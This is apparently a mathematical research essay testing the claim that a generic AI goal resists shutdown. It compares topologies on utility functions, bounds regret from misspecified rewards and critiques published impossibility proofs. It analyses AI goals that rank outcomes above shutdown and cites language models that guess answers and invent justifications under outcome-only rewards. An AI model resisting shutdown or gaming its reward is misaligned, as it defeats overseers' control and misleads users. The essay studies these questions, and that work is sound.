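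The reply also depends on networks having unlimited size, but any actual system has a fixed architecture. A ReLU network of a given architecture divides its inputs into at most *k* convex pieces, for some number *k*, and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. Lindsey proves that the minimum number of such pieces can't increase in a limit. If the outcomes form a cube, adding a tiny zigzag to any goal can take it above *k* pieces. The goals of that architecture, together with their limits, are therefore nowhere dense, and the remaining goals form an open dense set of goals the system can't have.

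On separate outcomes 0, 1, 2, ... the uniform topology causes a further problem, because no countable family is dense. Let u₀, u₁, u₂, ... be any list of goals, for instance all the computable ones, and take any goal u and any ε between 0 and 1. Define a new goal by

v(i) = (1 − ε) · u(i) or (1 − ε) · u(i) + ε,

whichever is further from uᵢ(i). The two candidates are ε apart, so v(i) differs from uᵢ(i) by at least ε/2. The new goal is within ε of u but at least ε/2 away from every goal on the list. Computable goals are therefore nowhere dense in this topology, and an open dense set may contain none of them. Under the pointwise topology they are dense, since we can match any finite list of utilities with fractions and put 0 everywhere else.

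Density among all goals doesn't imply density among computable goals, but sometimes the same proof works for both. To show that goals with a clear winner are uniformly dense, we moved a goal a fraction ε of the way towards some eᵢ. If the original goal is computable and ε is rational, the new goal is also computable. So goals with a clear winner are open and dense among the computable goals too.

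### Close goals with distant parameters

Training changes a network's parameters, so one might judge how close two goals are by their parameters instead of their utilities. Nearby parameters give nearby functions, but Petersen and colleagues prove that the converse fails. For any architecture with at least three neurons in its first hidden layer, and any of the usual activation functions, they construct functions that converge uniformly to zero even though the weights needed to compute them grow without limit.

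Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, give an explicit example with two ReLU neurons and no biases. Write ρ for ReLU, let the inputs x and y lie between −1 and 1, and let

gₖ(x, y) = k · ρ(kx) − k · ρ(kx − y/k²).

Since ρ never changes by more than its input does, |gₖ| is at most 1/k. But when y is positive and x lies between 0 and y/k³, only the first neuron is active, and gₖ has slope k². In any network of this shape, the slope is a sum of at most two products of an incoming and an outgoing weight, so some weight must be at least k/√2 in absolute value. For k = 1,000, the function stays within 0.001 of zero and its steep part is less than a billionth wide, yet any such network that computes it has a weight of at least 707 in absolute value.

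Conversely, distant parameters can give the same goal. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000, the function doesn't change. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) points out that such symmetries make raw distances between parameters hard to interpret. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) treats equivalent parameters as one point and measures distance by the network's outputs on its training sample, so differences on other inputs don't count.

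A fixed architecture can also approximate a goal as closely as we like without being able to have it. Petersen and colleagues conjectured that this doesn't happen for ReLU networks under the uniform topology, and proved it for one hidden layer. Lindsey disproves the conjecture with two inputs and hidden layers of three and two neurons. The networks compute

ρ(M · g + h₁) − ρ(M · g + h₂),

where g is never negative. As M grows, the large terms cancel wherever g is positive and leave h₁ − h₂. Where g is zero, ρ(h₁) − ρ(h₂) remains. No network of that architecture can compute the limit. (According to Lindsey, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 found the example in a search that she directed.) Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, give another counterexample, with hidden layers of four and six neurons. If someone trains such a network to match the values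 and slopes of their limit function, the error can approach zero but never reach it, and the parameters diverge along the way.

Capping the parameters makes the set of goals F compact, as in the meagerness proof, so the pointwise and uniform topologies agree on it. Any uniformly closed subset of F is compact, and it stays compact in the coarser pointwise topology, where compact sets are closed. F is also complete, so it is a Baire space. The parameters induce the same topology on F, because if goals in F converge to some goal, a subsequence of their parameters converges to parameters that compute that goal. If an AI is known to have a goal in F, the choice among these three topologies can't change which properties are generic.

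They may not be the parameters we started from, though. Berner and colleagues give the example of a neuron with incoming weights (r, 0) and outgoing weight 0, which computes the zero function. The function ρ(y)/k is close to zero in both value and slope when k is large, but every one-neuron network that computes it has parameters at least r away from those of the original neuron.

For smooth activation functions, finitely many measurements can even determine the whole goal. In *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, Grohs and Trödler (2026) prove this for networks that use tanh, a smooth function with values between −1 and 1. If a network has P parameters, its values at almost any 2P + 1 points determine the function everywhere. These values also determine the parameters, up to reordering neurons and flipping signs, if every hidden neuron has some non-zero incoming weight and some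 non-zero outgoing weight, and no two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias up to sign. For example, a network with ten inputs, twenty hidden neurons and one output has 241 parameters, so its values at almost any 483 points determine the function.

On any compact set of regular settings, the largest difference between two functions is at most a constant times their largest difference at the sample points. The constant can be large, so small measurement errors may leave a lot of uncertainty about the goal.

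The regular settings are generic in the space of parameters because they are what remains after removing finitely many flat slices. For ReLU networks, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that every architecture with at least two inputs and two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of parameters that the function determines, up to reordering and rescaling. The paper also constructs an open set of parameters that the function does not determine in this way, even though no neuron is redundant. When an architecture has both open sets, neither kind of parameter setting is generic.

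An advocate of step 2 could take the parameter space of one architecture as the ambient space, so that every point gives a goal that a network can have. But changing the sign of every weight and bias in the output layer reverses all of the network's preferences and leaves distances between parameter settings unchanged. The settings that give shutdown a higher utility than a given alternative are therefore a mirror image of those that give it a lower utility. Both sets are open, and both are non-empty if any setting gives the two outcomes different utilities, so neither preference is generic.

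## When closeness of goals limits the harm of optimising the wrong one

The designers of an AI usually have a particular goal in mind and want to know what happens if training misses it slightly. Suppose they intend the goal u but the AI ends up with v. An option is a lottery over the outcomes 0, 1, 2, ..., and a *menu* is the set of options open to the agent. The *regret* is the expected utility under u of the option that is best under u, minus the expected utility under u of the option that is best under v. Regret depends on the menu as well as on the two goals, so whether two goals count as close for practical purposes depends partly on what the agent can do.

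### The basic bound

If u and v differ by at most e at every outcome, the regret is at most 2e on any menu. Write u(p) for the expected utility of option p under u. An average disagreement can't exceed the largest one, so u(p) and v(p) differ by at most e for every option. Now let p be the option that is best under v, and let q be any other option on the menu. Then

u(q) ≤ v(q) + e ≤ v(p) + e ≤ u(p) + 2e.

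*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the same argument as a lemma for sequential decision problems. If no option is best under v, as can happen with the climbing goal, an agent that chooses an option within η of the supremum has a regret of at most 2e + η.

The factor of 2 is necessary. If u gives two outcomes 0.51 and 0.49 while v gives both 0.5, the two functions differ by only 0.01 on each outcome, but an agent optimising v is indifferent and may pick the outcome that is worse by 0.02 under u.

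Pointwise closeness gives no bound of this kind. Suppose outcome 0 is shutdown, and the designers' goal assigns it 0.9 and every other outcome 0. The goal vₙ is the same except that it assigns 1 to outcome *n*. As *n* grows, these goals converge pointwise to the designers' goal. But an agent with goal vₙ that can bring about outcome *n* will choose it over shutdown, and the regret is 0.9 however large *n* is. If *n* is a million, checking the AI's utilities for outcomes 0 to 999,999 would reveal no error.

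### What the agent can bring about

For a menu K, define

D_K(u, v) = the supremum, over all options p in K, of |u(p) − v(p)|.

Regret is at most 2 · D_K(u, v) on K and on any smaller menu drawn from K, by the argument for the basic bound. Different menus give different notions of closeness, and the uniform and pointwise topologies both arise this way.

If K contains every lottery, D_K is the uniform distance, because the lottery that yields outcome *i* for certain already has a disagreement of |u(i) − v(i)|.

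If K is a fixed finite menu, pointwise closeness is enough to bound the regret. For each option, some finite list of outcomes has total probability at least 1 − ε, and we can combine these lists into one. Suppose two goals agree to within ε on the combined list. Then the listed outcomes contribute at most ε to the difference in any option's expected utility, and the rest contribute at most another ε, so the regret is at most 4ε. But the list depends on the menu, so we have to know the agent's options before we know which outcomes to check.

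The same proof covers an infinite menu whenever, for each ε > 0, there is one finite list of outcomes that has probability at least 1 − ε under every option. Probabilists call such a family of lotteries *tight*. For example, suppose outcome *i* uses *i* units of energy, and the agent can choose any lottery with an expected use of at most 1,000 units. No such lottery gives more than 1% probability to uses of 100,000 units or more, since its expected use would then exceed 1,000. If two goals agree to within 0.01 on outcomes 0 to 99,999, the regret is therefore at most 0.04, even though the agent has infinitely many options, some of which give every outcome a positive probability.

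Tightness is also necessary for pointwise closeness to make D_K small. If a menu isn't tight, there is some ε > 0 such that, for every finite list of outcomes, some option gives more than ε probability to outcomes off the list. The goal that is 0 on the list and 1 off it matches the all-zero goal on the list, but their expected values for that option differ by more than ε.

An error like goal A's, a large disagreement at one distant outcome, causes no regret until the agent can reach that outcome, while an error like goal B's, a disagreement of 0.01 almost everywhere, never causes more than 0.02. As an AI becomes more capable, it can reach more outcomes, so with an error like goal A's, its regret can rise from zero to nearly 1 without any change in its goal.

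### Errors that are small on average

Training tends to reduce a goal's average error, which may leave large errors at some outcomes. Let w be a reference distribution, such as that of the training data, and let e now be the mean of |u(i) − v(i)| under w. Suppose no option gives any outcome more than C times its probability under w. Then the mean disagreement under any option is at most C times the mean under w, so D_K is at most Ce and the regret is at most 2Ce. If e = 0.01, the bound on regret is 0.2 for C = 10. For C = 100 the bound is 2, which is no restriction because regret can't exceed 1.

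We can remove the factor of 2 by comparing the two options directly. Let p be best under v and let q be any other option. Since v(p) − v(q) is not negative, adding it to u(q) − u(p) gives

u(q) − u(p) ≤ the sum, over all i, of (q(i) − p(i)) · (u(i) − v(i)),

where p(i) and q(i) are the probabilities of outcome *i*. Both lie between 0 and C · w(i), so they differ by at most C · w(i), and the sum is at most Ce. The bounds become 0.1 for C = 10 and 1 for C = 100.

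These bounds can't be improved. Suppose v gives 1 to every outcome, and u does too, except on a set of outcomes with probability 0.01 in training, where u gives 0. The mean error is 0.01. An agent optimising v is indifferent between its options. If C = 10, it may take one that gives the bad set a probability of 0.1, for a regret of 0.1. If C = 100, it may take one that is certain to lead to the bad set, for the maximum regret of 1.

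For example, a developer can have a language model write *n* answers to a question and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. Here C is *n*, because an answer can be chosen only if it is among the *n* drafts, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the chance that a given draft is that answer. If the reward model's mean error on single drafts is 0.01, then choosing among 10 drafts by its scores lowers the expected true score by at most 0.1 compared with choosing by the true scores. With 100 drafts, the bound is 1, which doesn't rule out any possible loss.

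The mean error gives the pointwise topology if every outcome has positive probability under w. In that topology, regret shrinks to zero as the mean error does. But whether an error of 0.01 is small enough depends on C, not on the topology. If the agent can reach an outcome that has probability zero in training, no finite C works.

### From small regret back to close goals

Small regret does not in general imply that two goals are close, because v and v/2 produce the same choices on every menu but can differ by as much as 1/2. To rule this out, we rescale both goals so that each has infimum 0 and supremum 1.

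We also have to consider more than one menu. An agent that can bring about anything picks its favourite outcome, so if u and v share a unique best outcome, the regret on the full menu is zero even if they rank everything else in opposite orders. So let d be the worst regret over all menus of two lotteries. Then whenever v rates p at least as high as q, u(q) exceeds u(p) by at most d. We claim that u and v therefore differ by at most d at every outcome.

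To keep the proof short, assume that each goal attains its infimum and supremum. If not, we can use outcomes that come as close as we like. Let *a* be an outcome with *u*(*a*) = 0, *b* an outcome with *v*(*b*) = 1, and *i* any outcome.

- If v(i) ≤ v(a), an agent with goal v may choose a over *i*. So u(i) ≤ u(a) + d = d, which is at most v(i) + d.
- If v(i) > v(a), some lottery gives b probability *r* and a probability 1 − *r*, and has the same expected utility under v as outcome *i*. This means that v(i) = r + (1 − r) · v(a), so r ≤ v(i). The agent is indifferent and may choose the lottery, whose expected utility under u is at most *r*. So u(i) ≤ r + d ≤ v(i) + d.

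Replacing u and v by 1 − u and 1 − v reverses both goals but does not change the condition on d, so the same argument gives v(i) ≤ u(i) + d.

If e is the uniform distance between two rescaled goals, we therefore have

e ≤ d ≤ 2e.

For an agent that might face any choice between two lotteries, worst-case regret and uniform distance are equal up to a factor of 2, so rescaled goals converge uniformly exactly when the worst-case regret shrinks to zero. No pointwise measure of closeness has this property, because the goals vₙ in the shutdown example converge pointwise while the regret stays high.

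### Regret in sequential decisions

Skalse and colleagues prove bounds of the same form for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. A reward function R assigns a number to each transition from a state s to a state s′ by an action a. The value J(π) of a policy π is its expected total reward, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

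Different reward functions can rank all policies in the same order. *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, for some function Φ of the state. In the discounted sum of rewards along a path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, so every policy's value changes by the same amount. *S′-redistribution* shifts reward among the states that an action might lead to without changing the action's expected reward. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by these two changes and multiplication by a positive number.

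STARC stands for "standardised reward comparison", and any distance built in the following way counts as a STARC distance:

1. Replace each reward function by a standard representative of all those that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. The rule that picks the representative must be linear.
2. Divide the representative by its norm, unless it is zero.
3. Measure the distance between the results, using any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm.

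The first two steps serve the same purpose for reward functions as rescaling to infimum 0 and supremum 1 did for goals on outcomes. Two reward functions are at distance zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way.

Let d be a STARC distance, and write range(R₁) for the difference between the highest and lowest values that any policy has under R₁. Skalse and colleagues show that there are positive constants L and U such that, for any reward functions R₁ and R₂:

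- if R₂ rates one policy at least as high as another, choosing it loses at most U · range(R₁) · d(R₁, R₂) by R₁'s measure;
- for some pair of policies, the loss is at least L · range(R₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The result for rescaled goals has this form too, with L = 1 and U = 2, and it holds for infinitely many outcomes. The STARC constants depend on the environment and the norms. The STARC proof relies on the equivalence of norms in finitely many dimensions, so it doesn't rule out U growing as we add states.

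Skalse and colleagues also show that any two distances with both an upper and a lower bound of this kind are within constant factors of each other, because each is within constant factors of worst-case regret, measured as a fraction of the range. They describe STARC as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between reward functions. That description is fair if one cares about the worst case over all pairs of policies, but they call this a fairly strong definition of regret and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

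Using a STARC distance instead of a norm can change which properties are generic, even with finitely many states. Under any norm, the reward functions that rank all policies equally are nowhere dense, because they form a linear subspace that is not the whole space (provided the agent has any real choice). Under a STARC distance, they are at distance zero from each other and at least some fixed distance from every other reward function, because step 2 scales the others up to size 1. So they form an open set that isn't meager. Scaling up weak preferences makes sense if we care about what an agent will choose, since 0.001 · R and −0.001 · R rank all policies in opposite orders.

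#### EPIC and later distances

EPIC, the earlier distance whose results varied little with the choice of distribution, removes potential shaping but not redistribution. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised reward functions over a chosen distribution of transitions, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Its creators proved a regret bound for optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues extend that bound to all pairs of policies, but it uses the overall size of R₁ instead of the range used in the STARC bound. The overall size includes rewards for transitions that can never happen, so it can be very large even when the agent's policies barely differ in expected return.

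EPIC also lacks a lower bound, as does DARD, a variant that takes the environment's dynamics into account. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this for DARD with an environment that cycles through three states whatever the agent does. Two reward functions give 0 to every transition in the cycle and differ only on transitions that cannot occur. All policies are equally good under both functions, but the DARD distance between them is positive.

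Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and computed the regret for 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same kind of norm. In a simulated reaching task with continuous states, they had to estimate the STARC distance from samples. The estimated distance between the true reward and a version with potential shaping was about 0.9, although the correct distance is 0. The other estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates are in the right order, but putting them into the formula would not give a useful regret bound.

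EPIC was designed to be independent of the environment, whereas a STARC distance depends on where the agent will act. Skalse and colleagues don't regard this as a serious limitation, since developers can sample transitions from the environment they care about. That works for a robot in a known laboratory, but it is less convincing for an AI that might create situations nobody has sampled, where developers may not know what options it will have.

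All these methods also need the true reward function for comparison. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for offline evaluation when a dataset contains the true rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) continues the work on EPIC and DARD, focusing on distances that take little computation because they don't require learning or evaluating policies.

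Researchers have to infer a reward that is in someone's head from behaviour, which requires an assumption about how people's choices reflect their preferences. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions that most such methods assume exponential discounting, while behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a STARC distance to study how much a wrong assumption like this can distort the inferred reward. Their analysis suggests that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. A regret bound is of little use unless we can show that the distance in it is small.

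### Approximately aligned goals

A goal is *approximately aligned* with a target goal on the numbered outcomes if the two differ by at most e at every outcome, where the tolerance e is below 1/2. An agent with such a goal has regret of at most 2e on every menu.

Under the pointwise topology, the approximately aligned goals are nowhere dense, for the same reasons as the goals that favour shutdown. They form a closed set, and every neighbourhood leaves some outcome unrestricted, so we can set its utility to 0 or 1, whichever is further from the target's value. That puts the new goal at least 1/2 away from the target at that outcome. (Without the limit on e this could fail, since every goal is within 1/2 of the one that gives 1/2 everywhere.)

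Under the uniform topology, the set of approximately aligned goals contains the open ball of radius e around the target, so it is not meager. It isn't residual either, because if a goal differs from the target by more than e at some outcome, a small enough ball around that goal contains no approximately aligned goals.

An advocate of the argument from generic goals can therefore use the pointwise topology to prove that a generic goal isn't even approximately aligned with human values. But, as with shutdown, the same proof works for any other target, so a generic goal isn't approximately aligned with making paperclips either. Under the pointwise result, a goal is also misaligned if its only error is at an outcome the agent can never reach. On a fixed finite menu, the goals with a regret of at most 0.04 are not meager, because they include every goal that matches the target to within 0.01 on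 a suitable finite list of outcomes and so contain a non-empty pointwise open set.

With finitely many outcomes, approximately aligned goals can be extremely rare without being topologically negligible. Suppose the utilities of ten outcomes are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and the target's values all lie between 0.01 and 0.99. The probability that a random goal is within 0.01 of the target on every outcome is 0.02¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷, but these goals still fill a small cube with positive volume.

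#### A claim that safe systems have measure zero

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a stronger claim about neural networks. According to one of its theorems, the parameter settings that make a ReLU network robustly safe, to within a tolerance ε, have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in parameter space. Yao concludes that finding a safe system by search would require a computer larger than the known universe.

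The proof defines a parameter setting's safety margin as the smallest distance from any input to the network's decision boundary, and counts the setting as safe if this margin is at least ε. If the safe settings had positive volume, one of them would be a density point, meaning that safe settings fill nearly all of every small enough ball around it. Yao then changes the parameters to shrink the margin below ε, and concludes that every ball around the point contains an unsafe setting.

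But the proof also assumes that the margin varies continuously with the parameters. If a setting has a margin of 2ε, all sufficiently close settings have margins above ε, so a whole ball around it is safe. The argument for unsafe neighbours applies only to settings with a margin of exactly ε, on the edge of the safe set. Even there, one unsafe setting in every ball wouldn't contradict density, which is about proportions, just as irrational numbers make up almost all of every interval even though every interval contains rational numbers.

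For a counterexample, take a network with bounded inputs that does harm only when its output is positive. If all its weights are 0 and its output neuron's bias is −1, it outputs −1 for every input, and any small enough change to the parameters keeps the output negative. That network is useless, but the same reasoning applies to a useful one whose output is at least a fixed amount below the harmful level on every input.

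Yao gives a second theorem to extend impossibility results from perfect safety to approximate safety. The proof treats systems with error at most ε as a subset of those with error at most some smaller number δ, but the inclusion goes the other way, since a looser standard admits more systems. The larger set can have positive volume even if the smaller one has volume zero, as with a ball and a single point inside it.

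Yao's own simulation also points against the claim. Of 50,000 randomly sampled linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the threshold of 0.01. Yao presents this figure as support for the theorem, but if safe policies had no volume, random sampling would almost certainly have found none. The simulation doesn't directly test the theorem, which is about ReLU networks.

The paper also proves a theorem about training. If the safe settings form a set at least two dimensions smaller than the parameter space, a generic smooth path misses it. But training doesn't follow a generic path, because gradient descent moves towards low values of a loss function. Suppose there are three parameters x, y and z, the loss is x² + y², and the safe settings are the line where x and y are both 0. Continuous gradient descent starting at a distance of 1 from the line never reaches it, so the theorem's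 conclusion holds. But it gets within 0.001 of the line by time 3.5 and stays within that distance, so training succeeds if settings that close are safe enough.

Yao also argues that verifying safety is computationally intractable. These objections don't apply to that argument, because it doesn't depend on how much volume the safe systems take up.

### When a tiny error changes the choice

Even when regret is small, a slight change in an agent's goal can completely change what it does. If an agent rates two options at exactly 0.5, adding a millionth to either rating makes it pick that option.

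In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) analyses this effect for Markov decision processes, with large language models in mind. The value of an action, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards, changes by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest change in any reward, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, changing rewards by up to 0.001 changes these values by at most 0.1. For comparison, the values can range from 0 to 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

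Policies don't have this stability. Suppose finitely many actions tie for best in some state and the agent's rule picks one of them. Xu raises the value of a different tied action by ε and works backwards to find a reward function that produces the new values. This reward function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, but the other action is now the only best one, so the agent switches to it. Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't help. If ten actions tie, the change raises that action's probability from 1/10 to 1.

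The switch loses nothing under the original reward function, because the two actions were equally good. More generally, Skalse and colleagues' lemmas imply that if two reward functions differ by at most e on every transition, optimising one instead of the other loses at most 2e/(1 − γ). For e = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.2, again on a scale of 100.

Xu uses the instability to explain failures of trained language models. For example, a model that gets rewards only for correct final answers may guess the answer by a shortcut and then invent a justification. Sound and invented reasoning tie under such a reward, so a small change can switch the model from one to the other. This doesn't contradict the regret bound, because the reward function was never close to the users' goal. Invented reasoning scores much lower under the users' goal than under the reward function. That disagreement causes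 the problem, and the tie affects when it shows up.

If the best option on a menu has a utility more than 2e above the next best, an error of at most e in each option's utility can't change the choice. But with many options, this gap is usually small. If *n* options have independent utilities, uniform between 0 and 1, the average gap is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.09 for ten options and about a millionth for a million. A generic goal has no ties on such a menu, but errors too small to measure can still change which option the agent chooses.

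Xu proves that *entropy regularisation*, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random, makes the policy vary continuously with the reward. For a single choice, the agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(v/T), where v is the option's utility and T is the strength of the reward for randomness. With T = 0.1, an agent facing utilities of 0.5 and 0.501 picks the better option 50.25% of the time, so changing one utility by a thousandth barely affects its behaviour.

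The drawback is that the agent sometimes chooses an option it knows to be worse. Given two options with utilities of 0.9 and 0.5, it chooses the worse one 1.8% of the time. If there is one option at 0.9 and a million at 0.5, it chooses the better one only about once in 18,000 tries, and its expected utility is barely above 0.5.

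## Is there a right topology for goals?

The regret bounds support using the uniform topology to study how much harm a slightly wrong goal can do, but they don't show that we should also use it to determine which properties of goals are generic. Physicists comparing possible spacetimes and economists comparing people's preferences and beliefs face a similar choice. Some look for one topology that is right for every question, while others fit the topology to the purpose or derive it from behaviour. A sceptic doubts that claims about what is generic in infinite spaces tell us anything about what is likely.

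### One topology for every question

In general relativity, a metric determines the distances and durations between nearby points of spacetime. Nobody can measure a metric exactly, so we could never confirm a property that vanishes after an arbitrarily small change to the metric. According to Fletcher's *Similarity, Topology, and Physical Significance in Relativity Theory* (2014), Stephen Hawking and others proposed that a property of spacetime can be physically significant only if it is stable, meaning that it survives small enough changes to the metric. Which changes are small depends on the topology on the set of metrics, so some physicists have looked for a single canonical topology.

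They mostly use two classes of topologies. In a compact-open topology, a neighbourhood restricts a metric only on some compact region. In an open topology, it restricts the metric everywhere, within a tolerance that can shrink as quickly as we like with distance, as in the m-topology on goals. Fletcher (2020), in *Global Spacetime Similarity*, discusses three examples that led the physicist Robert Geroch to think the first class too coarse and the second too fine:

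- Take flat spacetime and add a bump of height *m* centred at distance *m* from the origin. As *m* grows, the bump gets higher and moves away. These metrics converge to flat spacetime in the compact-open topologies, because the bump eventually leaves every bounded region. Geroch thought that intuitively they should not.
- Now centre the bump at the origin and give it the height 1/(m² + r²) at distance r. It shrinks to zero everywhere as *m* grows. But the metrics don't converge to flat spacetime in the open topologies, because the tolerance can fall off faster with distance than the bump does.
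- Multiply any metric by a positive number λ. This only changes the units of measurement, yet in the open topologies the result does not vary continuously with λ.

All three examples have counterparts among goals. The goals eᵢ are bumps that move away, and they converge to the all-zero goal in the pointwise topology. The goals that give every outcome the value 1/n shrink to zero everywhere, but they don't converge when the weights grow without limit. With such weights, multiplying a constant goal by 0.999 also moves it infinitely far. The uniform topology gives the answers Geroch wanted in all three cases, and Fletcher reads Geroch's examples as a demand for something like uniform convergence.

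Fletcher also proves that no topology on metrics can meet this demand while keeping addition and scaling continuous. A similar conflict arises for goals if utilities can be any real numbers. Suppose addition and scaling are continuous, and any neighbourhood of the all-zero goal that contains a goal also contains every goal at least as close to zero at each outcome. Let u(i) = i². The goals u/n converge to the all-zero goal, so any neighbourhood of it contains u/n for some n. For m ≥ n, a bump of height *m* at outcome *m* is no higher than u/n there, since m ≤ m²/n, so the neighbourhood contains every such bump. The bumps therefore converge to zero even though they grow as they move away, which is what Geroch's first example was meant to rule out. Fletcher's own topology for metrics avoids the conflict because addition is not in general continuous in it.

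For goals with values between 0 and 1, the uniform topology passes all three tests, so the conflict doesn't arise. The uniform topology is therefore the best candidate for a canonical topology. Under it, however, it is false that a generic goal resists shutdown, even in the minimal sense of ranking something above shutdown, because neither the goals that do this nor the goals that don't form a negligible set.

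The objection to Geroch's tests is that they already depend on a purpose. Fletcher points out that a topology can be too coarse or too fine only for a particular use, and he takes Geroch's examples to be about global similarity. Suppose an AI can reach only outcomes 0 to 999. A difference between goals that appears only past outcome 999 does not affect what the AI does, so there is no reason to insist that a sequence like e₁, e₂, e₃, … should not converge to the all-zero goal.

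### A topology for each purpose

In *Definitions and Contextualism for Topologies on the Space of Spacetimes* (2015), Fletcher argues that no single topology can do everything people want, such as determining which sequences converge, which families vary continuously, and which properties are stable or generic. Fletcher therefore concludes that physicists should choose a topology to suit the problem. For example, Geroch suggested a geometric test of whether a family of four-dimensional spacetimes varies continuously. In the simplest case, we stack the spacetimes into a five-dimensional space and check whether the combined metric is continuous. Fletcher shows that this is equivalent to continuity in the compact-open topology.

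In the compact-open topology, it is also true that a generic spacetime contains a closed timelike curve, a path along which a traveller could return to their own past. Fletcher gives this as an example of a misleading conclusion. A neighbourhood in this topology restricts the metric only on a compact region. If the spacetime extends beyond every such region, we can always add a closed timelike curve outside the restricted one, and small changes to the metric then don't remove it. We used the same argument to show that a pointwise-generic goal ranks some outcome above shutdown, with that outcome in place of the closed timelike curve.

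On this view, the claim that "a generic goal resists shutdown" is incomplete until we say what the topology is for. Pointwise closeness is enough to bound the harm from a wrong goal on a known, finite menu, and under it the claim is true in its minimal sense. If the agent might face any menu, bounding the harm requires uniform closeness, under which the claim is false.

People might pick a topology because it leads to the conclusion they want. Relabelling goals can make almost any set of them generic, but people don't need such an artificial method, because the pointwise and uniform topologies are both respectable choices and lead to different conclusions about shutdown.

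Even researchers with good reasons for their choices can reach very different answers. Curiel's *Measure, Topology and Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology* (2014) describes two estimates of the probability that the universe went through a long period of very rapid early expansion, called inflation. The standard measure on a simple family of model universes has an infinite total, so one has to calculate the probability on larger and larger finite portions and take a limit, which depends on how the portions grow. In the same way, half of all whole numbers are even if we count them in the usual order, but only a third are if we list two odd numbers before each even one. Gibbons and Turok considered how universes leave inflation and found an extremely low probability, while Carroll and Tam considered how universes enter it and found an extremely high one. Curiel thinks both choices had strong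 and physically plausible justifications.

One reply is to fix the purpose first and derive the topology from it. For example, if the purpose is to measure worst-case regret over menus of two lotteries, the two-sided regret bound for rescaled goals shows that uniform distance is the only measure of closeness, up to constant factors. Someone who starts with that purpose can't later switch to the pointwise topology just because it gives a more alarming result about shutdown. They also have to accept whatever else their chosen topology implies. Anyone who adopts the pointwise topology to show that goals generically resist shutdown must also accept that a generic goal ranks something above ruling the world.

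Choosing a topology to suit a purpose helps only if the purpose is the one the argument needs. Step 2 of the argument, that an AI's goal will be generic unless something makes it special, is a prediction about where goals come from. Regret instead measures how much damage a wrong goal does. A topology suited to step 2 would have to treat two goals as close if training could easily have produced one instead of the other. Distance between a network's parameters is one attempt at this, and under it, neither preference about shutdown is generic.

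### Letting behaviour decide

A third view is that two goals are close if agents with those goals behave similarly. Economists have worked on this idea for decades, usually with preferences instead of utility functions. A preference records which of any two options an agent likes better, but not by how much.

Their standard topology on preferences is the *topology of closed convergence*. Suppose an agent strictly prefers x to y. We would like an agent with nearly the same preference to choose x′ over y′ whenever x′ is close to x and y′ is close to y. Chambers and colleagues report that closed convergence is the smallest topology with this property, if the options are lists of numbers and the preferences are continuous and locally strict. (Locally strict means that near any pair of options where the first is at least as good as the second, there is a pair where the first is strictly better.)

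No preference over the separate outcomes 0, 1, 2, … is locally strict, because each outcome is as good as itself and has no other outcomes near it. We can still require each strict preference to survive a small enough change of goal. The pointwise topology guarantees this, even for choices between lotteries, because pointwise closeness controls expected utilities on any fixed finite menu. So if behaviour only has to be stable one choice at a time, the pointwise topology is fine enough, and a generic goal ranks something above shutdown.

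Economists don't agree on how much continuity to require, however. *Concepts of similarity for utility functions* (Back 1986) studies a generalisation of the compact-open topology that matches closed convergence on preferences, and a coarser topology under which a consumer's demand is still upper hemicontinuous. For a consumer with a bounded budget, this means roughly that if utility functions converge, and choices that are best under them converge too, the limiting choice is best under the limiting utility function. Among numbered outcomes, a condition like this can hold even when regret is large. In our earlier example, the goals vₙ give shutdown 0.9, outcome *n* the value 1, and everything else 0. Their best outcomes don't converge, so the condition holds, but an agent that pursues them has a regret of 0.9 under the limiting goal.

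#### From utilities to preferences

In *Final topology for preference spaces*, Schenone (2021) requires a model to vary continuously with preferences exactly when it varies continuously with utility functions. This requirement determines the *final topology*, in which a set of preferences is open if the utility functions that represent them form an open set.

If we include total indifference, the preference that ranks all options equally, then every neighbourhood of it contains every preference, because we can scale any utility function down towards the constant 0 without changing the preference it represents. A model whose outputs lie in a Hausdorff space, such as the real line, can then be continuous only if it gives every preference the same output, so economists have a good reason to exclude total indifference. Schenone also uses the scaling argument for a theorem that only the empty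 set and the whole space are open, but this is incorrect. The preferences that rank outcome 1 strictly above shutdown also form an open set, because the utility functions with u(1) > u(0) do.

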